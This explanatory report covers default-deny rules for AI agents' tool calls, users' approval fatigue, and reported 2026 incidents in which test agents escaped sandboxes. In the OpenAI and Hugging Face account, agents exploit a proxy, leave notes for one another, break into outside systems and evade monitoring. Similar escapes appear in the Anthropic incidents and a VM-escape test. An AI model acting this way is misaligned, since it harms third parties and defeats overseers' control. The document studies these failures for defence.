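In the developers' tests on an ordinary workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. Redis, a widely used database, handled 75,200 write requests a second in the sandbox and 75,500 outside it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. However, the Redis test mainly used the fixed rules. When the supervisor had to handle each message, a round trip between two programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20. This delay would hardly slow an agent, since a single request to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second.

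There is less evidence that Sandlock confines programs. It passed ten simple checks, such as refusing to read a file outside the permitted folders, but none involved a determined attacker. Four common development tools ran without changes once the developers had given the tools access to their temporary folders, but there has been no wider test of compatibility. Sandlock also does not protect against kernel bugs, and its developers recommend a microVM for hostile code from several customers.

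## How are default-deny rules for tool calls written, and what do they cost?

Suppose a customer called Dana emails a shop to ask where her parcel is, and the shop wants its email agent to reply only to her. An operating-system sandbox cannot enforce that rule, because the agent's mail tool makes the same system calls whether it writes to Dana or to a stranger. In both cases, it connects to the mail service and passes the encrypted message to the kernel with `sendto`. An egress allowlist doesn't help either, because both messages go to the same permitted host.

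More complex rules at this level have the same limit. *ClawLess* can close all outgoing connections once an agent has read a sensitive file. But the shop's agent must read Dana's order before answering her, so the rule would block the reply along with any leak. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) lists recipient allowlists and spending limits among the rules that sandboxes do not enforce.

### Checking the call and its arguments

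The recipient is still visible one step earlier, in a tool call such as `send_email(to="dana@example.com", body="...")`. The harness can check the call's arguments, as well as the tool's name, before it runs the tool. For Dana's question, the list might be:

```
if the tool is read_order and the order is Dana's: allow
if the tool is send_email and "to" is Dana's address: allow
for any other call: refuse
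```

The check can also consider earlier events. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a tool that records which messages and tool results may have influenced each call. One of its rules blocks a message to an outsider if the message depends on both untrusted text and secret data. FORGE allows the same `send_email` call if its contents come only from a public document. FORGE is not always default-deny, because a setting determines what happens when no rule allows or forbids a call.

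### Where the rules come from

The simplest method is for a person to write the rules once. Uchibeke's Open Agent Passport is a signed file that might list the web addresses an agent may contact and cap each payment at $5,000. Checking a call against it took a median of 53 milliseconds. In a live test with a bounty for attackers, 74.6% of attempts to manipulate the model succeeded under permissive rules, and none of 879 succeeded under restrictive ones. Uchibeke both developed the passport and reported the test.

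It is easy to write rules that block every attack if they can also block legitimate work. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) tested a fixed policy that forbade any change to files or email. Under this policy, their agent completed none of 20 office tasks, compared with an average of 14 without a policy.

Narrower rules take more skill to write. Provos, who wrote Systrace and has long experience of the problem, says in *IronCurtain* that most people give up and allow everything. His new assistant lets users write their rules in English. They can write, for example, that the agent may change the local copy of a project but must ask before sending changes elsewhere. According to his account, quoted in Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* (2026), a language model translates the text into rules, and further steps generate test cases and compare the rules with the user's intent.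 A fixed program then allows each call, refuses it or asks the user.

Translating written policies into rules can go badly wrong, even when no agents are involved. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) examined two policies of the kind organisations use to control access to records. An author and three language models each turned the written restrictions into rules. Used unchecked, these rules would have withheld 16% to 78% of the access the policies granted. Nearly all the conflicts involved requests that other rules in the same policy allowed.

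Fixed rules also can't include details that change with each request, such as a customer's name. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports 16 runs that its checks wrongly flagged on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks, such as banking and email, with malicious instructions planted in the material the agent reads. In 15 of these runs, the user had named the recipient only in the text of the request, which the allowlist did not use.

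A language model can instead write new rules for each request. Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, gives the model the request, the tool descriptions and any information the developer trusts, such as a list of email addresses. For a request to answer Alice's urgent work email, the model wrote a rule that allowed `send_email` only from Alice, to addresses at work.com, with "urgent" in the subject line.

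That rule could produce two kinds of error. If Alice's agent answered an urgent message with the subject "Server down", the rule would block a harmless action that the task needs. Such wrong refusals waste the user's time and leave work unfinished. If the agent put "urgent" in the subject of an email to a colleague who had no connection to the matter, the rule would allow an action that the task does not need. An attacker could exploit such wrong permissions.

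With Conseca, an agent running on Gemini 1.5 Pro completed an average of 12 of the 20 tasks, two fewer than without it. Conseca sometimes blocked steps that were not strictly necessary, such as creating an empty summary file, and the agent could not find another way to proceed. The security test was small, with one planted email that asked the agent to forward security messages. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one in which the user had asked the agent to do what urgent emails requested.

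Rules written before a task begins cannot include facts that the agent discovers later. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets a model revise the rules after each tool result. Because that result may contain an attacker's text, a separate program checks whether the revision narrows or widens the agent's permissions. Narrower rules take effect immediately, and wider ones need approval.

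With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% and kept the agent about as useful as before. In that test, the system automatically approved every change that widened the rules, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every later widening, no attack succeeded. The main results come from the benchmark's standard attacks, which were not adapted to Progent. Progent also substantially reduced the attack success rate in a separate test with an adapted attack and users who made mistakes.

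Developers can also derive rules from logs, as Systrace did with system calls. *AgentGuardian* (2026) learns an agent's usual sequence of tools and range of inputs from recorded runs. The resulting rules can wrongly block a legitimate request because its input is unusually large.

### Sapien, from request to refusal

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, combine rules written for one task with a record of what the agent has done so far. In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. A plain list of permitted tools would have to include `send_money`, with any recipient and any amount. Sapien works as follows:

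1. Before the agent starts, a language model receives the request and the tools' documentation. It sees no emails, web pages or bank records, where an attacker could have planted instructions.
2. The model drafts the rules, reviews the draft against a checklist and corrects it.
3. The finished rules permit the agent to call `list_transactions` and then `send_money`, but only to someone who paid the user in the past week and only for the amount received. Short Python functions make these comparisons.
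4. Sapien adds the rules to the agent's instructions, so the agent can plan around them.
5. The agent calls `list_transactions`. The rules permit this, so Sapien lets the tool run and stores the result.
6. Suppose a note attached to one transaction tricks the agent into requesting a payment to a stranger. Sapien compares the recipient with the stored transactions, finds no match and refuses the call.
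7. The agent receives a message that identifies the failed argument and includes the code of the failed comparison. It can then request the correct refund, without any question to the user.

Some requests don't include all the details needed to write the rules. If a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks on an online to-do list, Sapien first permits the agent only to fetch the list. The model then writes further rules based on what the list contains. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore influence the rules, although Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated the choice of tasks to whoever writes it. Other conditions are too vague to check with code, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, so Sapien asks another model a yes-or-no question.

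Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and could fool every model that read untrusted text. They then checked whether the rules left any route to the attacker's goal, partly by having another model search the rules for one. This is a harder test than replaying standard attacks, because the search adapts to each set of rules. The test assumes that the model writing the initial rules is trustworthy.

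On AgentDojo, Sapien blocked 93–95% of 949 combinations of task and attack, depending on the model. A list of permitted tool names, also written for each task, blocked 83–87%. The difference was greater on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks with more than 600 tools. Tiffany and colleagues designed attacks for it that misuse the tools a task requires. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien blocked 65% of these attacks, and the list of names blocked 32%.

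More than four-fifths of the attacks that remained possible on each benchmark depended on meaning. For example, an agent summarizing job interviews can change a rejection into a strong recommendation. The tool, the file and the order of the calls are correct, and only the text is wrong. A fixed comparison can't judge that text, just as a system-call filter can't check a recipient.

Sapien's wrong refusals mostly came from guesses about data the model had not seen. One rule required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the booking system listed the hotel as "London Luxury". Other rules left out a tool the agent needed for reading. Across four models, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents without it. These tasks contained no attacks, so the result doesn't show how many of the user's tasks an agent would complete while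 under attack.

Finer rules did not always reduce the number of tasks agents completed. On Toolathlon, Sapien's agents generally completed more tasks than agents limited to a list of tool names. The model writing that list had to either allow a sensitive tool completely or withhold it, and it often withheld tools that the task turned out to need. Sapien could allow such a tool within narrow limits.

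These limits work best on tools with a single purpose. The effects of a tool that runs any Python program depend on the code it is given, and checking that code is much harder than checking a recipient. For the Toolathlon test, Tiffany and colleagues removed the general Python tool from all the agents and required Sapien to restrict terminal commands.

### ceLLMate and web requests

Browser agents act by clicking and typing, so their tool calls reveal even less about what an action will do than calls to a Python tool. A click at the same position may open an email on one page and delete it on another. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *ceLLMate* that blocking a particular tool was not enough either, because when they stopped an agent from going directly to a site, it searched for the site and clicked the result.

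ceLLMate instead checks the requests that the browser sends to a web site. Adding an item to a basket and placing an order produce different requests, whichever buttons the agent clicked. The site's developers, or another trusted group, publish a map that gives each important request a name, such as `PlaceOrder`. They also publish rules that use those names, for instance one that allows an order up to a chosen amount.

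In ceLLMate, when a user requests a purchase under $50, a model selects the fewest prepared rules that the task needs and fills in the limit. The user confirms the selection, and a browser extension enforces it. Choosing from prepared rules is easier than writing new ones, but the rules still need careful design. An agent with a limit of $50 per order could place two orders of $49, so ceLLMate can also limit the number of orders.

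Meng and colleagues tested three models on 209 shopping, travel and software tasks, and each model chose the wrong set of rules for between two and eight of them. Some of the wrong choices were too broad, others were too narrow, and a few confused similar things, such as a wish list and a shopping basket. The researchers compared the choices with labels they had agreed on, but no agent carried out the tasks, so the test doesn't directly show how much work the errors would have prevented. ceLLMate also rejects requests that do not name a site, such as "purchase a coffee maker", which makes it somewhat less useful in a way this test does not measure.

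To test ceLLMate's security, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. Each script attempted something the active rules forbade, such as deleting a project, and ceLLMate blocked all 12. This shows that the enforcement works, but the test did not cover misuse of permitted actions, such as posting a harmful comment when the task allows comments.

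### AgentWarden and rules learned from logs

*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) addresses excess permissions in OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent. OpenClaw offered at least 15 tools for every task, although summarising a document typically used one. The paper's system, AgentWarden, sorts each request into one of six types, such as summarising, web research or email. It then hides the tools that type does not need and checks every call to the remaining tools.

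AgentWarden learns which tools to allow for each type by trial and error on logged and simulated tasks. The training rewards completed tasks and penalises unused tools and blocked calls. In production tests, this produced a useless policy that permitted only a memory search, whatever the task. The incentive to remove unused tools had evidently become too strong, and the simulation had not penalised the resulting failures enough. AgentWarden now detects such a policy and falls back on hand-written lists.

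AgentWarden hardly affected the attacks in AgentDojo. With DeepSeek-chat and one standard type of attack, the success rate fell from 90.3% to 88.9%. AgentWarden's rules mainly remove dangerous tools such as the command shell, but an AgentDojo attacker can often use ordinary email or payment tools. Sidik and Rokach explain that these attacks arrive through tool results, while AgentWarden governs tool calls. This is only part of the explanation, because most of the attacks still need a tool call to do harm, and Progent stopped nearly all of them at that point.

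Sidik and Rokach also found that one agent framework could bypass the check by running shell commands directly on the computer, without sending a tool call through AgentWarden. Rules on tool calls therefore still need an operating-system sandbox underneath them.

| | Sapien | ceLLMate | AgentWarden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | AgentDojo and Toolathlon | 209 tasks for choosing rules; GitLab tasks for attacks | AgentDojo |
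| Models | Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 (choosing rules) | DeepSeek-chat |
| Attacks | 93–95% blocked on AgentDojo, 65% on Toolathlon | 12 of 12 blocked | Success rate down 1.4 percentage points |
| Harmless tasks lost | 1–5 of 97 on AgentDojo; success rate within 4% on Toolathlon | Not measured | 1 of 97 |
| Delay | 43–100 seconds per AgentDojo task to write the rules, 148 on Toolathlon | 7–15% on page navigation | 0.34 seconds per tool call |
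| Human work | None for each task | Site map and rules for each site; user confirms each task | Six task types, fallback lists and 273 labelled examples |

The attack figures in the table can't be used to rank the systems, because each team gave the attacker different powers. A small loss of tasks also means little without the attack results. AgentWarden lost only one task on AgentDojo, but it left almost every attack possible.

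Default deny does not have to reduce an agent's usefulness if the list of allowed tools is right. In *OverAct* (2026), a benchmark of 720 episodes, exact lists of the necessary tools greatly reduced excess access without lowering task completion. The researchers could write those lists because they already knew which tools each task required, which a real system cannot count on knowing. The result suggests that when default deny keeps an agent from completing a task, the cause is usually a mistake in the rules.

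### Interruptions over 100 tasks

Tiffany and colleagues count individual refusals, which makes it possible to estimate how often such rules would interrupt somebody. On AgentDojo, Sapien refused 54 calls in 388 runs without attacks, or 0.14 per task. On Toolathlon, it refused 233 calls in 108 tasks, or 2.16 per task. Over 100 tasks, that gives:

| | AgentDojo | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| Refused calls | 14 | 216 |
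| Refused calls the agent did not get past | 10 | 35 |

In the second row, the AgentDojo figure counts refusals that were not followed by a permitted call, and the Toolathlon figure counts refusals that the agent did not resolve within one retry.

Sapien never asks the user. Suppose a company changes it to ask a person whenever the agent gets stuck, the company's tasks resemble the benchmark's, and nobody is attacking, so every refusal is wrong. The company would then face about 10 questions per 100 short tasks and 35 per 100 long ones. If Sapien asked at every refusal, those numbers would be 14 and 216, respectively.

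The last assumption probably makes these numbers too high, since an agent can go wrong without an attacker, so some of the refusals may have been correct. Repeated attempts also inflate them. On AgentDojo, all 54 refusals occurred in 20 runs, so asking once per task would reduce the figure to about five questions per 100 tasks. Those interruptions would still matter, because 11 of the 20 runs failed.

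A rougher estimate for Progent is about 24 requests for approval per 100 tasks. Only 6% of its rule changes needed approval, but a task can involve several changes, and this estimate assumes four per task, as in the example that Shi and colleagues use to explain the system. In a separate test of 400 ordinary tasks, AgentWarden refused about 22 harmless file writes, or between five and six per 100 tasks.

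Waiting may annoy users more than questions do. On Toolathlon, each refusal delayed Sapien's agent by 7 to 11 seconds, which adds up to 25 to 40 minutes over 100 tasks. Writing the rules took about four hours in total. Tiffany and colleagues suggest reusing rules for similar tasks, which would save time, but someone would have to maintain the stored list.

### Upkeep that nobody has measured

None of these papers tracks a set of rules over months as the tools change. Meng and colleagues come closest by describing the work of writing and maintaining a map of a site's requests. They wrote their GitLab map, which covers 51 kinds of request, by hand. Developers would have to revise such a map whenever a site adds a kind of request, changes a request's inputs or moves a price that a rule reads from the page. If the map is incomplete, the user may be no better protected than without ceLLMate.

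Sapien avoids part of this work by writing new rules for every task from the current documentation. But it depends on that documentation being accurate and the model reading it correctly. In one AgentDojo case, the model got the name of an input wrong, so the real input had no restriction. AgentWarden's learned policy covers a fixed set of 17 tools, so adding a tool would require new training or a hand-written rule.

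The papers also do not measure how many rules people edited, how long the repairs took, or how many users eventually approved everything or switched the checks off. Each benchmark kept its tools fixed during the test, so the results do not show how many tasks would fail if someone renamed an input or replaced a tool, as glibc's developers did when they switched from `open` to `openat`.

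## What has happened to agents' restrictions in use?

The research on tool-call rules does not show how many users end up approving everything, but Anthropic has published some figures for Claude Code. Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked its user before taking an action that no rule allowed. Users could answer each request, write rules that approved certain commands in advance, or skip the checks altogether.

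### How users loosened the checks

More experienced users gave Claude Code more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. The figures cover interactive sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, so part of the difference may come from the kind of person who uses the tool that heavily.

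Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic suggests that these users had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. But the most common reasons for interrupting were that the agent needed correction or missing technical details (32%) and that it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), neither of which shows that users were catching dangerous commands.

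Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives later figures, including some from users' settings files:

| Figure | What it measures | Sample and period |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | Permission requests that users approved | Claude Code users; no sample size or period given |
| 49.5% | Users who had written a rule approving some shell commands | Active users of the command-line version, June 2026 |
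| 5% | Users whose rules approved every shell command | The same |
| 43% | Users whose rules approved any program in a language such as Python | The same |
| 62% | Users who had ever skipped the checks, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | Claude Code users; no separate date given |
| 25% | Sessions that started with the checks switched off | Interactive sessions; no separate date given |

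The 43% matters mainly because of how broad the rules are. Suppose the agent fixing `auth.ts` keeps asking to run short test scripts with Node, a program that runs JavaScript. The developer gets tired of answering and adds the rule `Bash(node:*)`, which approves every command that begins with `node`. Node will run whatever JavaScript the agent gives it, including code that deletes files or starts other programs, so this rule permits almost anything. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who had written a rule had written one this broad. Such rules were also becoming more common, by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

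The 62% is harder to interpret because it combines people who skipped every check with people who may have clicked "don't ask again" once. A sandbox may still limit what an approved command can do, but Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and Anthropic does not report how many of these users had turned it on.

### Approval fatigue

Developers who face dozens or hundreds of mostly harmless permission requests a day risk approval fatigue. An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the requests, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99% if only one request in a hundred were dangerous. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests they read those more closely. But people also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, so the comparison is weak evidence about safety.

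An experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers provides stronger evidence. They worked on coding tasks in an environment made for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%.

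They did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the decline, but not why they approved more than four in five at the start. Some may not have recognised the danger, and others may not have cared, since the code was not theirs and they had nothing to lose. Developers working on their own projects might do better, though Anthropic has not published a comparable test of them.

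Anthropic ran the same 1,053 commands through auto mode, in which a classifier model trained to recognise harmful actions decides whether to allow each command, instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. It let through six that the testers had stopped. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands.

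### A classifier in place of the user

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a classifier tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval.

Auto mode still applies users' own rules first, but it sets aside rules like `Bash(node:*)` that are broad enough to let any code run. It is therefore stricter than the settings chosen by people who had written such rules. For people who answered every request, an action that was not on their list used to wait for an answer, but now goes ahead unless the classifier blocks it.

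QEMU's developers made a similar change when they replaced an allowlist they could not maintain with a short list of calls to refuse. Anthropic's customers give the same kind of reason. Garner Health turned on auto mode for all 550 employees and no longer depends on hand-maintained command allowlists. At Gusto, frequent requests had been pushing engineers towards skipping the checks entirely.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the risks of their work. The comparison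 included only flagged sessions, so the percentages don't measure how often such harm occurs in ordinary ones.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, checks whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards in its products, to measure the models' full ability. An internal research model, never meant for release, did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

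The agents had no direct connection to the internet. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) explained that they could only install software packages, through a proxy on OpenAI's own network. The proxy was Artifactory, a product of the company JFrog, which fetches packages from public registries and keeps copies. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | The agents | OpenAI |
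|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, one left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file | No recorded response |
| 26 May | Used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet | An internal team noticed notes and forbidden internet access at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
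| 4–6 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders found the takeover, rebuilt Artifactory and told JFrog about the flaw |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | Had restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16–17 July | | After Hugging Face announced the break-in, asked as a customer whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Gained administrator rights over an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led staff to stop the tests that day |
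| 20–21 July | | Connected the two cases, told Hugging Face and made its role public |

The agents were looking for solutions to their test tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes. Most of the agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that OpenAI's grader would also check how they had found it. The break-in did not improve their scores.

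At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, copied four private code repositories, and obtained passwords and keys for several internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that they changed public models or datasets. The agents gained their access by making many attempts. According to Fortune (2026), the company counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed.

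### What the proxy was meant to do

OpenAI used Artifactory so that agents could install packages without contacting public registries directly. Its network controls were meant to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic, block connections to forbidden destinations, and show which model had done what. For ExploitGym, they amounted to an egress allowlist with one permitted destination.

On 9 July, an agent took over the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the direct connection, but the agent then reached the internet through Artifactory.

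Artifactory, which OpenAI had assumed would only fetch packages, had its own internet access, and flaws in it let the agents use that access for other requests. It was acting as a broker, with the same weakness as Chrome's browser process. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but the tests did not reveal the flaws in Artifactory, which nobody knew about.

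OpenAI had also meant to isolate test runs from each other, but it gave many of them the same Artifactory login, which let agents upload files as well as download packages. Agents first exchanged notes through this login, without exploiting a flaw. They used the upload permission, which they did not need for installing packages. The notes then made the flaws more dangerous, because an agent that found a way out could tell the others.

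The third assumption was that people would recognise a failure and act on it. Fifty-four days passed between the first known internet access through Artifactory and the alert that ended the tests. Staff had seen signs in late May, late June and early July, but the people who rebuilt Artifactory did not know about the notes or understand their importance. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs should have led to an earlier response. Hugging Face noticed the break-in within about five days through a system that uses a language model to sort its security alerts.

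OpenAI's first repair lasted less than two days. Responders removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the routes they had found and limited the requests agents could make. The rebuilt Artifactory came online early on 6 July, and by the first minutes of 8 July an agent had reached an outside website. The agents' way out was still through Artifactory, which had flaws the responders did not know about.

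A publicly documented bug in the Linux kernel contributed to the damage inside OpenAI. Agents used it on 19 July to take over one of the company's machines. As with Arrakis, a fix existed but nobody had installed it. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, criticises the company for leaving the bug unpatched for weeks.

### What OpenAI changed

From 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and at first cut off all outbound traffic from the research environment that had run it. It then removed Artifactory from that environment and required every workload there to run in a microVM. Five days later, it stopped all work with the research model that had caused most of the trouble.

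The longer-term repairs address the assumptions that failed. High-risk workloads are no longer allowed to reach the internet through another service, except a restricted one that supplies stored copies of web content. They also sit behind two independent layers of network controls, so one faulty service should not let a workload reach the internet. OpenAI also regularly tests these barriers with its own models.

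Monitoring has changed too. OpenAI already had models that read other models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but they were not running on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved some of these monitors with knowledge of the incident. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and in June nobody stopped the test. Under the new procedure, responders to the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

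OpenAI acknowledged that its first controls came "at the cost of research velocity". It later paused some training of its newest models, and on 26 August its largest planned training run of that type was still on hold. The company calls the cost significant but gives no figure in money or staff time. The repairs have not ended the problem. According to Green, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model in September after an agent contacted an outside chatbot.

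### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. In six runs, a model gained access to real organisations' systems. Four of the six involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

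In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, the model was in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests, had left the connection open, so the model could reach the internet without any sandbox failing.

The consequences were still serious. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company's database containing several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model broke into a company's web application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

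Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and found the three incidents the next day. It had not noticed them before the review, although the earliest dated from April. The two organisations it could reach at first had not noticed anything either. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

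In August, while collecting records for an outside review, Anthropic found a set of runs that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records of training, tests and other work. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to examine, and the search found no further case of similar severity.

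Anthropic also changed its explanation in the follow-up. In July, it had described the incidents as mainly operational failures, since the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and were too willing to risk harm to finish a task. It still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

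The two companies' failures need different remedies:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | Install packages through Artifactory only | No internet access |
| Cause | Flaws in Artifactory and a shared login that allowed too much | A connection left open by mistake |
| First known failure | 26 May 2026 | January 2026 |
| Tests stopped | 19 July | 23 July |
| Would a simple connection test have found it? | No | Yes |

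A tester could have found Anthropic's open connection by trying to load any public website from inside the environment. The same test at OpenAI would have failed to connect, so the environment would have looked secure. Finding OpenAI's problem required looking for flaws in the proxy.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now wants outside testers to check the configuration before every test and to let the model try to escape under supervision. It also wants them to confirm that each task has a solution, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the test environment. A new classifier monitors Anthropic's own tests and can block an action before it runs.

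Anthropic checked recent tests inside its own sandboxes and found no case in which a model had broken through the software that enforces them. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. This is weak evidence that configuration mistakes are more common than failures of the enforcing software, but the automated monitors that searched for both may detect one more easily than the other.

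Monitors can also make the same mistake as the model they watch. Anthropic replayed the first three incidents through its newer safeguards, and the live classifiers reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reads records afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's written reasoning and wrongly concluded that the environment was simulated.

### The missing denominator

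Neither company has published the number needed to calculate a failure rate from these incidents. For OpenAI, that is the number of test runs in which the agents tried to get out and the restrictions held. The 17,600 actions at Hugging Face can't be used instead, because they were all part of one successful attack.

Anthropic's figures come closer, but they don't give the rate at which its sandboxes failed. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those runs had an open connection, or in how many the model had any reason to look for one. If only a few hundred runs met both conditions, the rate among them would be far higher. The search of 481 million records has the same problem, because it covered many kinds of work in which no model was trying to break into anything.

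Anthropic estimated that, in everyday use, 80% of tool calls made through its public interface came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or human approval. Claude classified a sample of 998,481 calls to produce the estimate. It does not measure how often the safeguards stopped anything or how often agents got around them.

As with zero-days, the known incidents are only those that somebody noticed and disclosed. A company can't search old test runs as Anthropic did unless it kept records of them. Companies would also have little reason to publish the many sessions in which an agent met a restriction, gave up and finished its work another way.

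## How far does the comparison with programs hold for capable agents?

Nobody has published how often agents' restrictions hold, so forecasts about them lean on the longer record of confined programs. The argument makes three claims about programs and agents alike:

1. The interface through which the software acts keeps changing, so any list of permitted actions goes out of date.
2. People who depend on the software press for a wider list.
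3. The code that enforces the list has bugs.

If all three hold for agents, their allowlists will probably also need regular repair, become looser and sometimes fail under attack. Agents differ from programs in several ways, a few of which make an allowlist work better.

### A faster-changing interface

Linux gains about nine system calls a year, and Lix's developers can check their filter against a complete table of them. The interface of the personal agent OpenClaw changes much faster. Its users extend it with skills, which are written instructions for combining tools and may come with new programs. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, online marketplaces offered more than a million skills by May 2026, about six months after OpenClaw's release. The agent can also install skills and change its own code, so its interface may change during a task.

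Tool names on an agent's allowlist are also less reliable than system-call names. A program that calls `openat` cannot change what the kernel does in response. In most agents of this kind, however, a malicious skill can replace a trusted tool with its own program, and a list that permits the tool by name will permit the replacement. The paper recommends keeping the set of tools fixed and recording where each one came from. Developers could do that today, so this weakness comes from immature software and has little to do with language models.

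### Pressure that grows with ability

QEMU's developers added calls to their allowlist mostly because something broke without them. With agents, there is another reason to widen access, which is that a more capable agent can do more with it. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. Such access is now routine, and Anthropic says its developers are more productive as a result.

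Anthropic reports that safeguards and training have steadily reduced the chance of a failure, while the damage a failure could do keeps growing. A company that accepts more possible damage in return for a lower chance of failure is widening the allowlist on purpose, and it will have a reason to widen it again when the next model arrives. Agents' allowlists may therefore loosen further than those for programs have.

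### A virtual machine against a capable model

There is plenty of evidence that the code that enforces restrictions has bugs. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* argues that containers don't contain, because the kernel has flaws, and that agents are already good at combining several flaws. Trusted programs outside the sandbox can fail too, as Chrome's broker has. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*, reports the same weakness in coding agents, where a program outside the sandbox reads what the agent has written.

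An AI agent has escaped from virtual machines, which had seemed a safer choice. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a test in which a researcher at the company told an agent running on OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber to get out of a QEMU virtual machine and read a file on the host. After each success, the researcher improved the host's software and let the agent try again.

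| Host software | Flaws the agent used | Did a fix exist? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian 12, without the latest updates | A kernel flaw disclosed a few weeks earlier | Yes, not installed | The host crashed |
| Debian 12, fully updated | Two flaws in the library that connects virtual machines to the network | Yes, but not in Debian 12 | Escape |
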